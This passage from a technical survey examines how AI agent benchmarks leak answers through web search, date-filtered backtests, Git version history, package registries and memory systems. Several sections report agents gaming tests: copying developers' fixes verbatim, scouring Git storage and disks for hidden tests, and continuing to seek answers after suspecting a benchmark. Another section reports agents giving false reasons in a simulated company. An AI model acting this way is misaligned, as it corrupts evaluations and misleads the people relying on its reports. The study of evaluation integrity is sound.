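where $h_0(t)$ is the rate without contamination and each $x_k(t)$ switches from 0 to 1 once leakage of grade $k$ has occurred. The hazard ratio $\exp(\beta_k)$ shows how many times higher the rate then becomes. For explicit answers it ranged from 2.2 to 8.9, although the result for Medbullets narrowly missed statistical significance. For metadata it was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, which again suggests that a suspicious address is mostly a sign of a hard question. The model doesn't adjust for difficulty, so its ratios describe associations and don't prove causes.

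Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. A curated search service can still leak answers. Valyu, which appears to search restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was reported as 65% in one part of the paper and 78% in another.

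### Finding an answer or confirming one

Gemini's results raise another difficulty. An agent can open a leaked page and submit the right answer without having learned it there, because the model already knew it. The same is true of legitimate pages, since an agent that guesses the answer from memory and searches once to check it gets the same score as one that finds the answer on the web.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed collection and gave six models the remaining documents to search. The models averaged 6.2% correct, compared with 26.1% without a search tool.

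The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. This is plausible, but the collection still contained documents that looked relevant and weren't, which may have misled the agents. An agent that drops a guess after finding no support for it may also be acting sensibly. More than half of the agents' queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, which also supports the paper's conclusion, though some of those queries may have followed from good inferences about pages the agent had read.

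To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2% on these questions. With search, scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% for the same models on BrowseComp. People given only a web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general.

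Prior knowledge therefore probably explains much of the gap. This weakens the claim that a high score shows skill at searching, though it isn't a leak. Some of the gap could also come from search-time contamination, since any copies of BrowseComp's answers have had longer to spread. The new benchmark could develop both problems over time. It is on Hugging Face, where later agents may find it, and later models may learn its facts in training.

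### Forecasting tests and news from after the date

In a forecasting test, a search can reveal the answer even if nobody has published the question, because the answer is in the news. The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take months or years. Researchers often use *backtesting* instead. They ask about an event whose outcome they know and let the agent search only for information that was public by a chosen date. They usually enforce this limit with a search engine's date filter.

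Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warned with examples that search engines' date filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured the problem on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected roughly 100 pages per question using the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo, and a language model rated how much each page revealed about the answer. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with strong clues raises the figures to 71% and 81%.

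Later information got past the filters in several ways. One question, set in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2017 missile database that its owners had kept updating until 2023, and a 2016 article displayed beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date, such as one that was labelled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak information by omission, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentions no war.

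Forecasters usually receive a Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 events with different sets of pages. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer. A typical backtest would probably show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, and an agent would normally see such pages mixed with many others.

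Tao, Li and Fan made a more direct comparison in *ForecastGym* (2026). From 14 September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated the queries for 60 of the questions, with date filters on the services that had suitable ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the results.

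| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row comes mostly from results that were already public and from false alarms by the AI judge, so it is a baseline. The improvement with Serper wasn't statistically significant. With Tavily and Exa, Gemini appeared to forecast better than the prediction markets, whose prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions. On the results recorded in time, every model did worse than the markets.

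El Lahib and colleagues found that leaks were less common for recent dates, because pages had had less time to change. Tao and colleagues show that leaks can occur even after a gap of days or weeks. This may be partly because 44 of their 60 questions were about sports and culture, and sports sites often replace a preview of a match with its result. Exa's filter removed every page with a date that was too recent but let through pages without a date, which made up 61% of its results. Excluding undated pages as well would remove a great deal of admissible information, since only 37% of all the documents the researchers recorded had a date.

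Some evaluators add a second filter that checks the content of pages. In *OracleProto* (2026), Ma, Ruan and colleagues use a separate model to remove search results that mention later events. An audit found that 1.37% of the remaining results still leaked information about them. An agent in this test can retrieve up to 20 results per attempt. If leaks were independent, an attempt with 20 results would have a $1 - 0.9863^{20} \approx 24\%$ chance of including at least one. The real chance is probably lower because leaks are likely to cluster on certain questions. Many leaks may also not reveal the answer.

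Filtering pages by their content can't remove every clue, because the selection of pages can be a hint even when every page is old. Today's search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. *ForecastGym* avoids this problem by recording search results before the outcome, which preserves the selection as well as the pages.

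A backtest can reveal answers even if the agent doesn't search. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an evaluator in 2025 using a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can know the outcome in 2025 only if the answer is no. An agent that knows the test's date can infer this. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for an agent that knew they had already resolved.

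## Shells, package managers and version history

Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Evaluators provide it so that the agent can read files, run the program it has to repair and install any software that program needs. But the agent can also use the shell to download the repaired program from the internet. Sometimes the repair is already on the machine, so the agent doesn't need the internet.

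### What else comes with permission to install software

Most programs depend on libraries, which are collections of code that other people have written. A package manager downloads them from a registry, a public store that keeps many versions of each library. The programs in SWE-bench are often libraries themselves, such as Django, which people use to build websites. A registry that supplies an old version of one library for the test therefore also holds a newer version of the library the agent has to fix, and that version may contain the fix. If an evaluator allows package installation, the agent can download both, unless the evaluator also restricts which versions it can get.

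CAISI caught an agent using OpenAI's o3 installing a newer version of a library to see the fix. The agent also read the latest code on GitHub, and in one transcript it explained that it would download the developers' change for "a lesson". CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install dependencies, and reports that they used it mostly for that purpose. *GameLogicBench (2026)*, which tests agents on video game code, found that four combinations of model and harness retrieved the original source when they had network access.

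*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes why blocking GitHub was difficult at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. The software that set up the agent and ran the scorer also needed GitHub, and agents had good reasons to read the source of other libraries. Once GitHub was blocked, some agents looked in package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Blocking the whole web would have made some tasks impossible, including one that requires the agent to download a video from YouTube.

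Some of these downloads are not leaks. In one of Adams and colleagues' examples, an agent had to repair a function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and tried to download another release to read the function there. The agent said it wanted a much older release, from before recent changes to the function. A programmer who encountered the bug when it was new could have done the same, so the older code is probably admissible. Adams and colleagues are unsure about another agent, which found a program similar to the one it had to write and used it for inspiration without copying it. Programmers often solve a problem by relating it to one already solved.

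### How a copy of old code can contain the repair

Most software projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and a history of their changes. The usual program for this is Git. Each entry in the history, called a commit, is a snapshot of the whole project with a message and a link to the previous commit. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits.

To build a test from an old bug, benchmark developers usually copy the whole current repository and reset it to the commit just before the repair. This puts the right files in the working folder, but *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that a reset only moves a pointer. The later commits stay in Git's storage. Git eventually deletes commits that can't be reached from any branch or tag, but by default it waits for a grace period, and its log of past pointer positions can protect them for longer. Other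 branches and tags may still point to later commits, and Git does not delete those commits while they do.

The repair may therefore be in the agent's information state from the first step, because the agent could still bring it into its context. It comes with a message describing the bug and a record of exactly which lines changed. Evaluators start each trial from an image, which is a saved copy of a machine's files. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the image for one Django task and found that the version history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes in the part specific to that task. The setup script had removed the link to the online original, but this doesn't delete commits that are already on the disk.

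Deleting the whole history would close this channel, but it would also remove information the model is allowed to use. Programmers often read old commits to find out when a bug appeared or why someone wrote a function in a certain way. Epoch AI thought a model should have the history from before the repair, as a human developer would, but nothing from after it.

### The SWE-bench leak and its repairs

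When Epoch AI released a set of SWE-bench images in 2025, it warned that a model might reach future commits through version tags or through commits that no longer belonged to any branch. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one. According to CAISI, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered later that year that agents were finding information about the future state of the code in the version history.

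The benchmark's maintainers said they had believed their existing clean-up was sufficient. They also said the flaw had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, although the evidence at that point came from a quick preliminary search. Because they published the trajectories behind their leaderboard scores, other people could check them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* later confirmed that some models had read the human fix in the version history and copied it verbatim. It also found tasks where models didn't need to search, because the bug report in the prompt already described the fix in full.

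The maintainers responded by removing future commit history from the benchmark's images, and did more cleaning in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor. But other benchmarks had copied SWE-bench's design, and evaluators kept using old images. Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual, where some tags still led to later commits. The developers of SWE-PolyBench had fixed their published images but not the code that builds them, so rebuilding the images would have brought the flaw back.

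*Claw-SWE-Bench (2026)* measured how much the flaw raised scores on SWE-bench Multilingual. The code that built the benchmark's images had removed future history from Python projects but not from those in other languages. Some task descriptions also contained the number of the developers' proposed change, which an agent could use to find the right commit. The researchers ran eight models on the benchmark's 300 tasks before and after removing future history. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. None of the eight scored higher afterwards, which would be unlikely if the removal had made no difference.

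Poolside found the flaw during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Over one weekend, the score of its model Laguna M.1 on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The model had been finding reference solutions in the version history. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report (2026)* says that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to leaks through the history or the web. It reports scores from repaired images, and a review of those runs found no significant problem.

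Removing later commits doesn't remove other copies of the code. *Maco-RL (2026)*, which describes a method for training agents, reports that one model copied a finished implementation from a folder of build files. In a test from the benchmark FeatureBench, a model used a parallel source folder to recover the code it was supposed to write. The researchers had to delete the version history, these folders and any installed copies of the target program.

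### What CAISI found in its 2025 logs

CAISI searched the logs of evaluations it had run for other purposes, looking for successful solutions that depended on cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three AI reviewers read each transcript, together with the original score, the intended solution and examples of what to flag. Each gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case CAISI reported.

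| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agents found | Cases | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Secret strings or walkthroughs on the web | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | A more recent version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises from past competitions, and many competitors had posted their solutions online. CAISI found no such cases among its other models, which included Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1. For SWE-bench Verified, CAISI names five models that each attempted every task once. Two cases in $5 \times 498 = 2{,}490$ attempts is 0.08%, which agrees with the reported rate.

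The human checks make it unlikely that these six cases are false alarms, but they can't reveal cases that the AI reviewers missed, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates also exclude failed attempts, and CAISI says that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. For example, o3 tried to make the tests run on a newer installed version of the library instead of the code it was meant to repair, but this never worked.

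CAISI also used its tool to search for the history leak. It found that Opus 4 had viewed future commits, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. In one case, Opus 4 found a later commit that changed tests related to the bug. CAISI didn't count this as a success, though the changed tests could have given the model information about how the scorer would judge its work.

These figures suggest that leaks through the shell had very little effect on CAISI's scores for 2025 models. The most recent model CAISI names is GPT-5, so the figures provide little evidence about later models.

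### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8

In 2026, Cursor found far higher rates. Jain had an AI auditor examine 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting). The auditor saw the problem and the full trajectory but not whether the run had passed, so it could not treat success as a sign that the agent had looked up the answer. CAISI disclosed the outcome because its reviewers had struggled to tell from the transcript whether an attempt had succeeded.

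Of all trajectories, including failed ones, 57% had the agent find the developers' accepted change or the fixed file on the public web and reproduce it nearly verbatim, and 9% had it find the fix in the version history that came with the task. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution, and another obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

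Jain doesn't report a human check of the auditor's verdicts, so its error rate is unknown. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2 (2026)*, a revision of the same benchmark, reports a similar finding. A frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Cursor then built a stricter harness and ran the tests again. Before the agent starts, this harness replaces the project's history with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for a connection that lets the agent install packages from approved registries.

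| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Not stated | Under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
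| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, extra-high setting | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 Max's score fell far less than the 63% might suggest, presumably because it could fix many of the bugs without help. But the drops still changed comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Opus 4.6 Max shrank from 14.8 points in the standard harness to 6.0 in the strict one. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 models and settings that Jain lists for that benchmark.

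The size of the losses is harder to interpret. The strict harness deletes earlier version history along with later history, and blocks manuals along with published repairs, so some of the loss could come from removing information the agent is allowed to use. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories (2026)* uses a cleaner comparison for the history leak. It removes only the later history and leaves the working files unchanged, so the agent can still consult the earlier history.

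The strict harness may also have failed to block some leaks. Its approved registries could hold later releases of the program under repair, and o3 found repaired code this way in CAISI's tests. Jain describes the network control as a best effort and doesn't say whether it limits the agent to releases from before the repair. If agents still found some repairs in the registries, the true effect of leaks would be larger than the table suggests.

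Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Composer, which competes with the other models in the study, and Jain says that Cursor prefers tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, Cursor probably wasn't trying only to make its rivals look bad, because it reported that Composer had the largest loss on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain also says that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard score on that benchmark as reliable.

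The numbers also depend on Cursor's setup. Its images predated SWE-bench's repair, so the history-mining rate partly reflects a flaw that the maintainers had already fixed. The repair would not have affected the web lookups, which were much more common. Agents also tried to find existing bug fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

### Searching when the repair isn't there

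That prompt's effect makes sense if agents look for a repair mainly when they get stuck. Gui found this pattern after giving nine models, including Opus 4.8, 20 tasks from three large projects, among them the Linux kernel. Each model attempted each task three times in an environment with no network access and no future commits. Nearly every model tried to find the repair. The agents usually began with an honest attempt at the task. When this stalled, they looked for later commits, then searched Git's internal storage, and finally scanned the rest of the disk for newer code or hidden tests. They searched mostly on the hardest problems.

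Gui chose the tasks because they were hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so his results don't show how common it is in ordinary tests. He may also have counted some honest work, because he puts searches of installed packages in his most serious category. One task was to fix a package's dependency on another package, and an engineer might well start by checking which packages were installed. His definition is more lenient about version history. He treats routine viewing of the full history as honest even if it shows later commits, whereas *The Verification Horizon (2026)* lists ordinary viewing of the history among the evidence for history mining. Two auditors could therefore give very different rates for the same trajectories.

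Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that contained the answers, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence. Poolside's weekend jump shows that such training can reward the shortcut, and *Maco-RL* found the same behaviour in its training runs. Jain puts more emphasis on ability, describing smarter models as more resourceful at finding answers. Both explanations could be right, since a capable model may be better at both learning and using the shortcut. Gui's tests can't separate the two explanations, because he examined finished models and didn't control how developers had trained them.

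### How an environment can reveal that a task is a test

An environment can also contain evidence that somebody has already solved the agent's task. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the image had been built after the bug was fixed, so that copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that the developers had already fixed the bug and began searching for their fix instead of working out its own.

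According to Epoch AI's account of how SWE-bench images are built, the setup scripts generally don't fix the version of every piece of software they install. The rest is whatever version was current on the day someone built the image, so the code under repair may be from 2019 while the software around it is from 2025. Even if evaluators remove every later commit, an agent can infer from this mismatch that a search for the repair might succeed.

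The jq agent inferred only that the bug was old, which was not enough to know that it was being tested. A user might ask an agent to fix an outdated program without realising that a newer version exists. Still, a solved problem from a public project, presented as new, strongly suggests a test. Some models in Gui's study concluded that they were in a benchmark and kept looking for the fix anyway.

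*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) did not find that agents behaved better when they suspected a test, in a setting without any hidden answer. In its simulated company, AI agents assigned work on behalf of employees. Two employees had said in private messages that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed people, but one of them had to work with him. Other agents kept asking for reasons, so an agent could not be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the preferred task all at once.

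Of 140 agents based on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons. Some models showed substantial awareness that the situation might be a test, but Taraz and colleagues report that this did not suppress deception. The result comes from one scenario, and they call for further study.

The two cases may differ because the agent in the jq task could act on its suspicion by looking for the repair that the clue pointed to. In the simulated company, suspecting a test did not help the agent resolve the conflict between honesty, secrecy and the employee's wishes. This is only a guess, since Jain's example is a single trajectory and the two studies measured different behaviour.

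Agents can also suspect a test when there isn't one. Taraz and colleagues cite an AISI incident report in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. The agents explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet and affecting real people.

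## Persistent memory within and between tasks

The leaks in the last two sections came mostly from other people's work, such as a reposted exam question or a published repair. An agent can also gain information from its own earlier work, through notes it keeps from one task to the next or files that an earlier attempt left on the machine. This information can be experience that any good worker would use, but it can also include what amounts to a copy of the answer.

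### Five things called memory

Developers use the word "memory" for at least five things, which differ in who writes them and when the agent reads them.

| Kind | Who writes it | When the agent reads it | Does the evaluator intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The agent, during a task | When it looks them up | Yes, if the test allows memory |
| Inserted records | The harness, often using a separate model to extract them from past work | Automatically, at the start of a task or before every step | Usually, though the evaluator may not know what they contain |
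| Summaries of old context | The harness or the agent's own model, when the context gets too long | At every later step, in place of the original text | Yes, as part of the harness |
| Skills and instruction files | People, or a model that distils them from earlier tasks | When a task seems to call for them | Usually, unless they come from the test's own tasks |
| Leftover state | An earlier attempt, as a side effect of its work | When the agent comes across it or looks for it | Almost never |

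Memory systems often combine several of these. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tested three such systems on SWE-bench Verified. Mem0 searches its store at the start of a task and adds the results to the agent's instructions, where they stay until the task ends. The agent can also search the store or save a note itself. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general working principles, an index of recurring problems and a catalogue of skills to every call to the model. MemGovern gives the agent a tool for searching a fixed collection of "experience cards", which a model distilled from bug reports and repairs on GitHub.

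An inserted record enters the context $c_t$ without any action by the agent. A skill in a catalogue is reachable, and so part of $R_t$, but it doesn't enter $c_t$ until the agent opens it. If a summary omits a detail and the harness deletes the original, the detail is lost from both $c_t$ and $R_t$.

Evaluators usually want to remove leftover state. In internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the Git history from previous trials. This resembles the SWE-bench leak, except that the useful history came from earlier attempts rather than from the program's developers. Anthropic doesn't say how large the advantage was. Its guide recommends starting each trial from a clean environment, partly because leftover state can also lower scores. If earlier trials use up the machine's resources, several later trials may fail for reasons unrelated to the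 agent.

Leftover state also distorts the results of repeated trials. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time has a pass@2 of $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ if its attempts are independent. Suppose that files from the first attempt raise the second attempt's chance of success to 80%. The agent's pass@2 is then $1 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 88\%$, although it is no better at the task.

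### Writing, storing and retrieving

A memory has to survive several stages before it can help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, represent them as

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{write}} M \xrightarrow{\text{retrieve}} \widetilde{M} \xrightarrow{\text{agent}} \hat{a}$$

where $H$ is the history of past interactions, $M$ is what the system stores, $\widetilde{M}$ is what it retrieves for a new request and $\hat{a}$ is the agent's action. The action then becomes part of the history, and the cycle starts again. Information can disappear at any stage. The writer may omit a detail, or the right note may rank sixth when the harness retrieves only five.

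Writing something to memory can also change its meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, an assistant suggests declining future cold sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the history and moves on without accepting in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. The study tested four models with four memory systems, with the raw history, and with no memory. No combination handled both versions correctly in more than 23% of matched pairs.

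The researchers sorted the errors by the stage at which they arose. With Mem0, 28% of the errors arose because the stored memory no longer showed whether the user had agreed, and 35% because the system stored this information but failed to retrieve it. With MemOS, another system, the agent had the evidence in 47% of its errors and still chose the wrong action. This type of error made up 71% of the total when the agent received the complete conversation, so better storage alone would not have fixed the problem.

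Two full personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept some proposals that users had never accepted. They recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user, depending on the agent and the model. The conversations were synthetic, so the rates may differ in real use. In a test of whether an agent asks permission before it acts, an agent that acts on such a record might appear to ignore the user's wishes when it is following a false note about them.

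### The least that later steps need

A memory system can store a great deal and still lose an item the agent needs. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore define the Execution Information Requirement (EIR) as the minimum information, in bits, that must pass from the completed part of a task to the remaining part so that the agent can always finish correctly.

The definition groups together histories that call for the same future behaviour. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two possible histories, $u$ a sequence of future inputs and $Z$ the information that the agent receives separately, such as the task description. Let $F(x,u;Z)$ be the outputs that the remaining work requires. The two histories are equivalent if

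$$F(x,u;Z) = F(x',u;Z) \quad \text{for every allowed } u$$

If the possible histories fall into $N$ groups, then $\mathrm{EIR} = \log_2 N$ bits. For the timezone bug, six histories formed four groups, so the EIR was two bits.

How much an agent needs to remember depends heavily on what it will have to do later. Suppose it reads ten whole numbers, each from 0 to 99. If it must later be able to report any one of them, it has to keep all ten, which takes $10 \times \log_2 100 \approx 66$ bits. If it only has to report their total, $\log_2 991 \approx 10$ bits are enough, because there are 991 possible totals.

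The requirement also depends on what the agent can get without memory. If the calendar program's own files show which kind of time it expects, the next task doesn't strictly need a note about this, and the requirement is 0 bits. The note could still save the agent a long search, but EIR measures information, not the work of finding it. An evaluator who wants a task to test memory should therefore check that the agent can't look the fact up again.

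Mehrotra and colleagues divide the requirement, EIR, by the available storage capacity $C$ to get the "information pressure", $P = \mathrm{EIR}/C$. If $P$ is above 1, no agent can guarantee success in every case, though an agent may still guess correctly. If $P$ is at most 1, success is possible, but the memory system still has to keep the right information.

One of their experiments shows how a system can fail even when it has enough storage. Each step required a sum involving two earlier results, which could be any of the previous 16, and the memory had room for 16 results. A system that kept the last 16 got 93.4% of the steps right. A second system discarded whichever result had gone unused for longest, a common rule in computer storage, and got 41.0% right. When the researchers restored the results the second system was missing, its accuracy rose to 93.4%, whereas adding irrelevant results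 raised it only to 44.4%.

The requirement is harder to measure in real tasks, where nobody has written down which later steps depend on which earlier ones. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated it from records of 3,592 attempts at software tasks. Attempts with a higher peak requirement failed more often, but the association was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for attempt length and task difficulty.

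### Whether a delivered memory changed anything

EIR describes what an agent needs. Xu and colleagues developed MemUse to find out what an agent does with the memories it receives. MemUse examines each memory when the agent receives it. It reconstructs the exact text the agent saw, then removes that text from the context to find what the agent already knew. An AI judge then follows the agent's later actions and rates whether the memory was relevant, accurate and new, whether it influenced an action, and whether that action helped.

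Suppose the calendar agent receives the note that the code expects aware times, and then makes the function return an aware time. MemUse counts the note as "acted on" if nothing else in the context contained this fact. If the agent had already read a test that used aware times, the note was redundant and gets no credit for the change. An entry also counts if the agent explicitly credits it for an action, or switches to the course it recommends immediately after receiving it. General advice such as "run the tests" doesn't count without further evidence, since an agent would probably run them anyway.

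Xu and colleagues ran the same coding agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times without memory and four times with each memory configuration. MemGovern's cards stayed the same throughout. The other two systems started each run with no memories and accumulated them from task to task. The table shows one of the two Mem0 configurations, which had very similar results.

| | MemGovern | Mem0 | TencentDB | No memory |
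|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 73.4% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| Extra cost per attempt | 8.8% | 38.1% | 293.2% | – |
| Average share of delivered entries that were relevant | 15.1% | 1.4% | 28.5% | – |
| Relevant entries that the agent did not use | 51.3% | 77.1% | 75.1% | – |
| Attempts with at least one beneficial entry | 4.0% | 4.5% | 7.05% | – |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. TencentDB has the highest relevance mainly because its block of working principles counts as relevant to every task. The agent acted on this block in only 9 of the 1,996 attempts that received it.

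The agent acted on 714 entries. The judge rated 421 of these as beneficial, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and couldn't determine the effect of the other 213. About half of the 714 didn't influence an action until after the step at which they arrived, so a reviewer who checked only the agent's immediate response would miss many of them.

Individual successes can be misleading evidence that memory helps. In 71 attempts, an agent with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed, but only 6 of these attempts contained a beneficial memory entry. The other 65 successes were probably due to chance, since the runs without memory also varied, solving between 71.8% and 75.0% of tasks.

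The agent still succeeded in 5 of the 16 attempts with harmful memories. In one of them, a TencentDB skill written for a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of a documentation program, but the agent reproduced the bug, realised its mistake and solved the task.

The small effect on scores makes sense if each SWE-bench task already comes with nearly everything needed to solve it. Of the 383 attempts with beneficial entries, 260 were on tasks that all four runs without memory had solved, which also suggests this. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that can't be solved without remembering something.

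The method's main weakness is its reliance on one AI judge. Programs check that the judge read the steps it cites, but not that it understood them. The judge's ratings also describe a single recorded attempt, so they can't show what would have happened without the memory. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this directly by restoring or withholding a result and comparing the outcomes. Their approach gives stronger evidence but requires new runs, whereas MemUse works on existing records.

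### When the supplied memory contains the repair

Xu and colleagues also found that some of MemGovern's cards came from the history of the bugs used in the benchmark. One card's advice matched the official fix for a bug in Sphinx, a documentation program. The card came from an earlier proposed change that the developers later copied into that fix. Other cards came from competing attempts to fix a bug used in the benchmark, or from discussions quoted in the task description.

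This is a leak if the result is used to claim that the agent can fix new bugs, but the agent did nothing wrong. It searched the cards before editing any code, as MemGovern's prompt suggested. This would hardly count as cheating under AISI's definition. A solution that relied on such a card would still count under CAISI's definition if the evaluator hadn't meant to supply the card.

The leak seems to have had little effect on the score. Xu and colleagues linked three cards from related attempts or discussions to 7 of MemGovern's 84 beneficial entries. MemGovern ran for 2,000 attempts, so even if all seven had turned a failure into a success, they would have added only 0.35 percentage points. Xu and colleagues checked only selected cards, so there may be more overlap.

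Leaked information from a bug's own history can also make an agent's work worse. One card summarised a proposal to fix a bug in the web framework Django by removing an optimisation, but the developers eventually corrected the optimisation instead. The judge rated this card harmful in all four runs. An evaluator who looked only for leaks that raise scores would miss cases like this.

A fixed collection of cards is easier to check than one that grows during the test. The evaluator can compare every card with the benchmark's tasks before the first run and remove any card that overlaps. Notes that an agent writes during the test don't exist before the first run, so the evaluator has to inspect them afterwards or decide in advance which ones the agent may keep.

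### One shared fact under different protocols

The benefit of memory depends on what the evaluator lets the agent keep between tasks. Suppose a test consists of two bugs in the calendar program. An agent has a 40% chance of fixing either bug if it doesn't know that the program requires timezone-aware times, and an 80% chance if it does. It always discovers this while working on the first bug, but too late to help fix it. If the evaluator lets the agent keep its memory, the agent writes the fact down for the second task.

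The same model has an expected score of $(40\% + 80\%)/2 = 60\%$ if the agent keeps its memory between tasks and 40% if its memory is reset. The 40% measures how well the agent does on a bug in an unfamiliar program, while the 60% measures its average performance over a sequence of two bugs, starting with no experience.

Neither figure is the 80% that a customer would get after the agent had worked on the program for a while. The average depends on the length of the sequence. Over $n$ bugs that all depend on this fact, it is

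$$\frac{40\% + 80\%(n-1)}{n} = 80\% - \frac{40\%}{n}$$

which gives 60% for two bugs and 76% for ten. A published score with memory kept is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also says how many related tasks came before each one. A score for each position in the sequence would be more useful than the average.

The 60% also depends on how well the agent writes notes. If it recorded the fact only after a successful repair, its chance on the second bug would be $0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 40\% = 56\%$, and the pair would average 48%. An agent that records only its successes can also miss useful lessons from its failures. In Xu and colleagues' study, of the 331 beneficial entries whose original task had a known result, 73 came from tasks the agent had failed.

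These figures don't show whether the note was admissible. The scores would be the same if the first attempt had stored the second bug's published repair and this also led to success 80% of the time.

Evaluators use several protocols for memory, and the same agent would get quite different scores under them.

| Protocol | Score in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reset before every task | 40% | Performance without experience |
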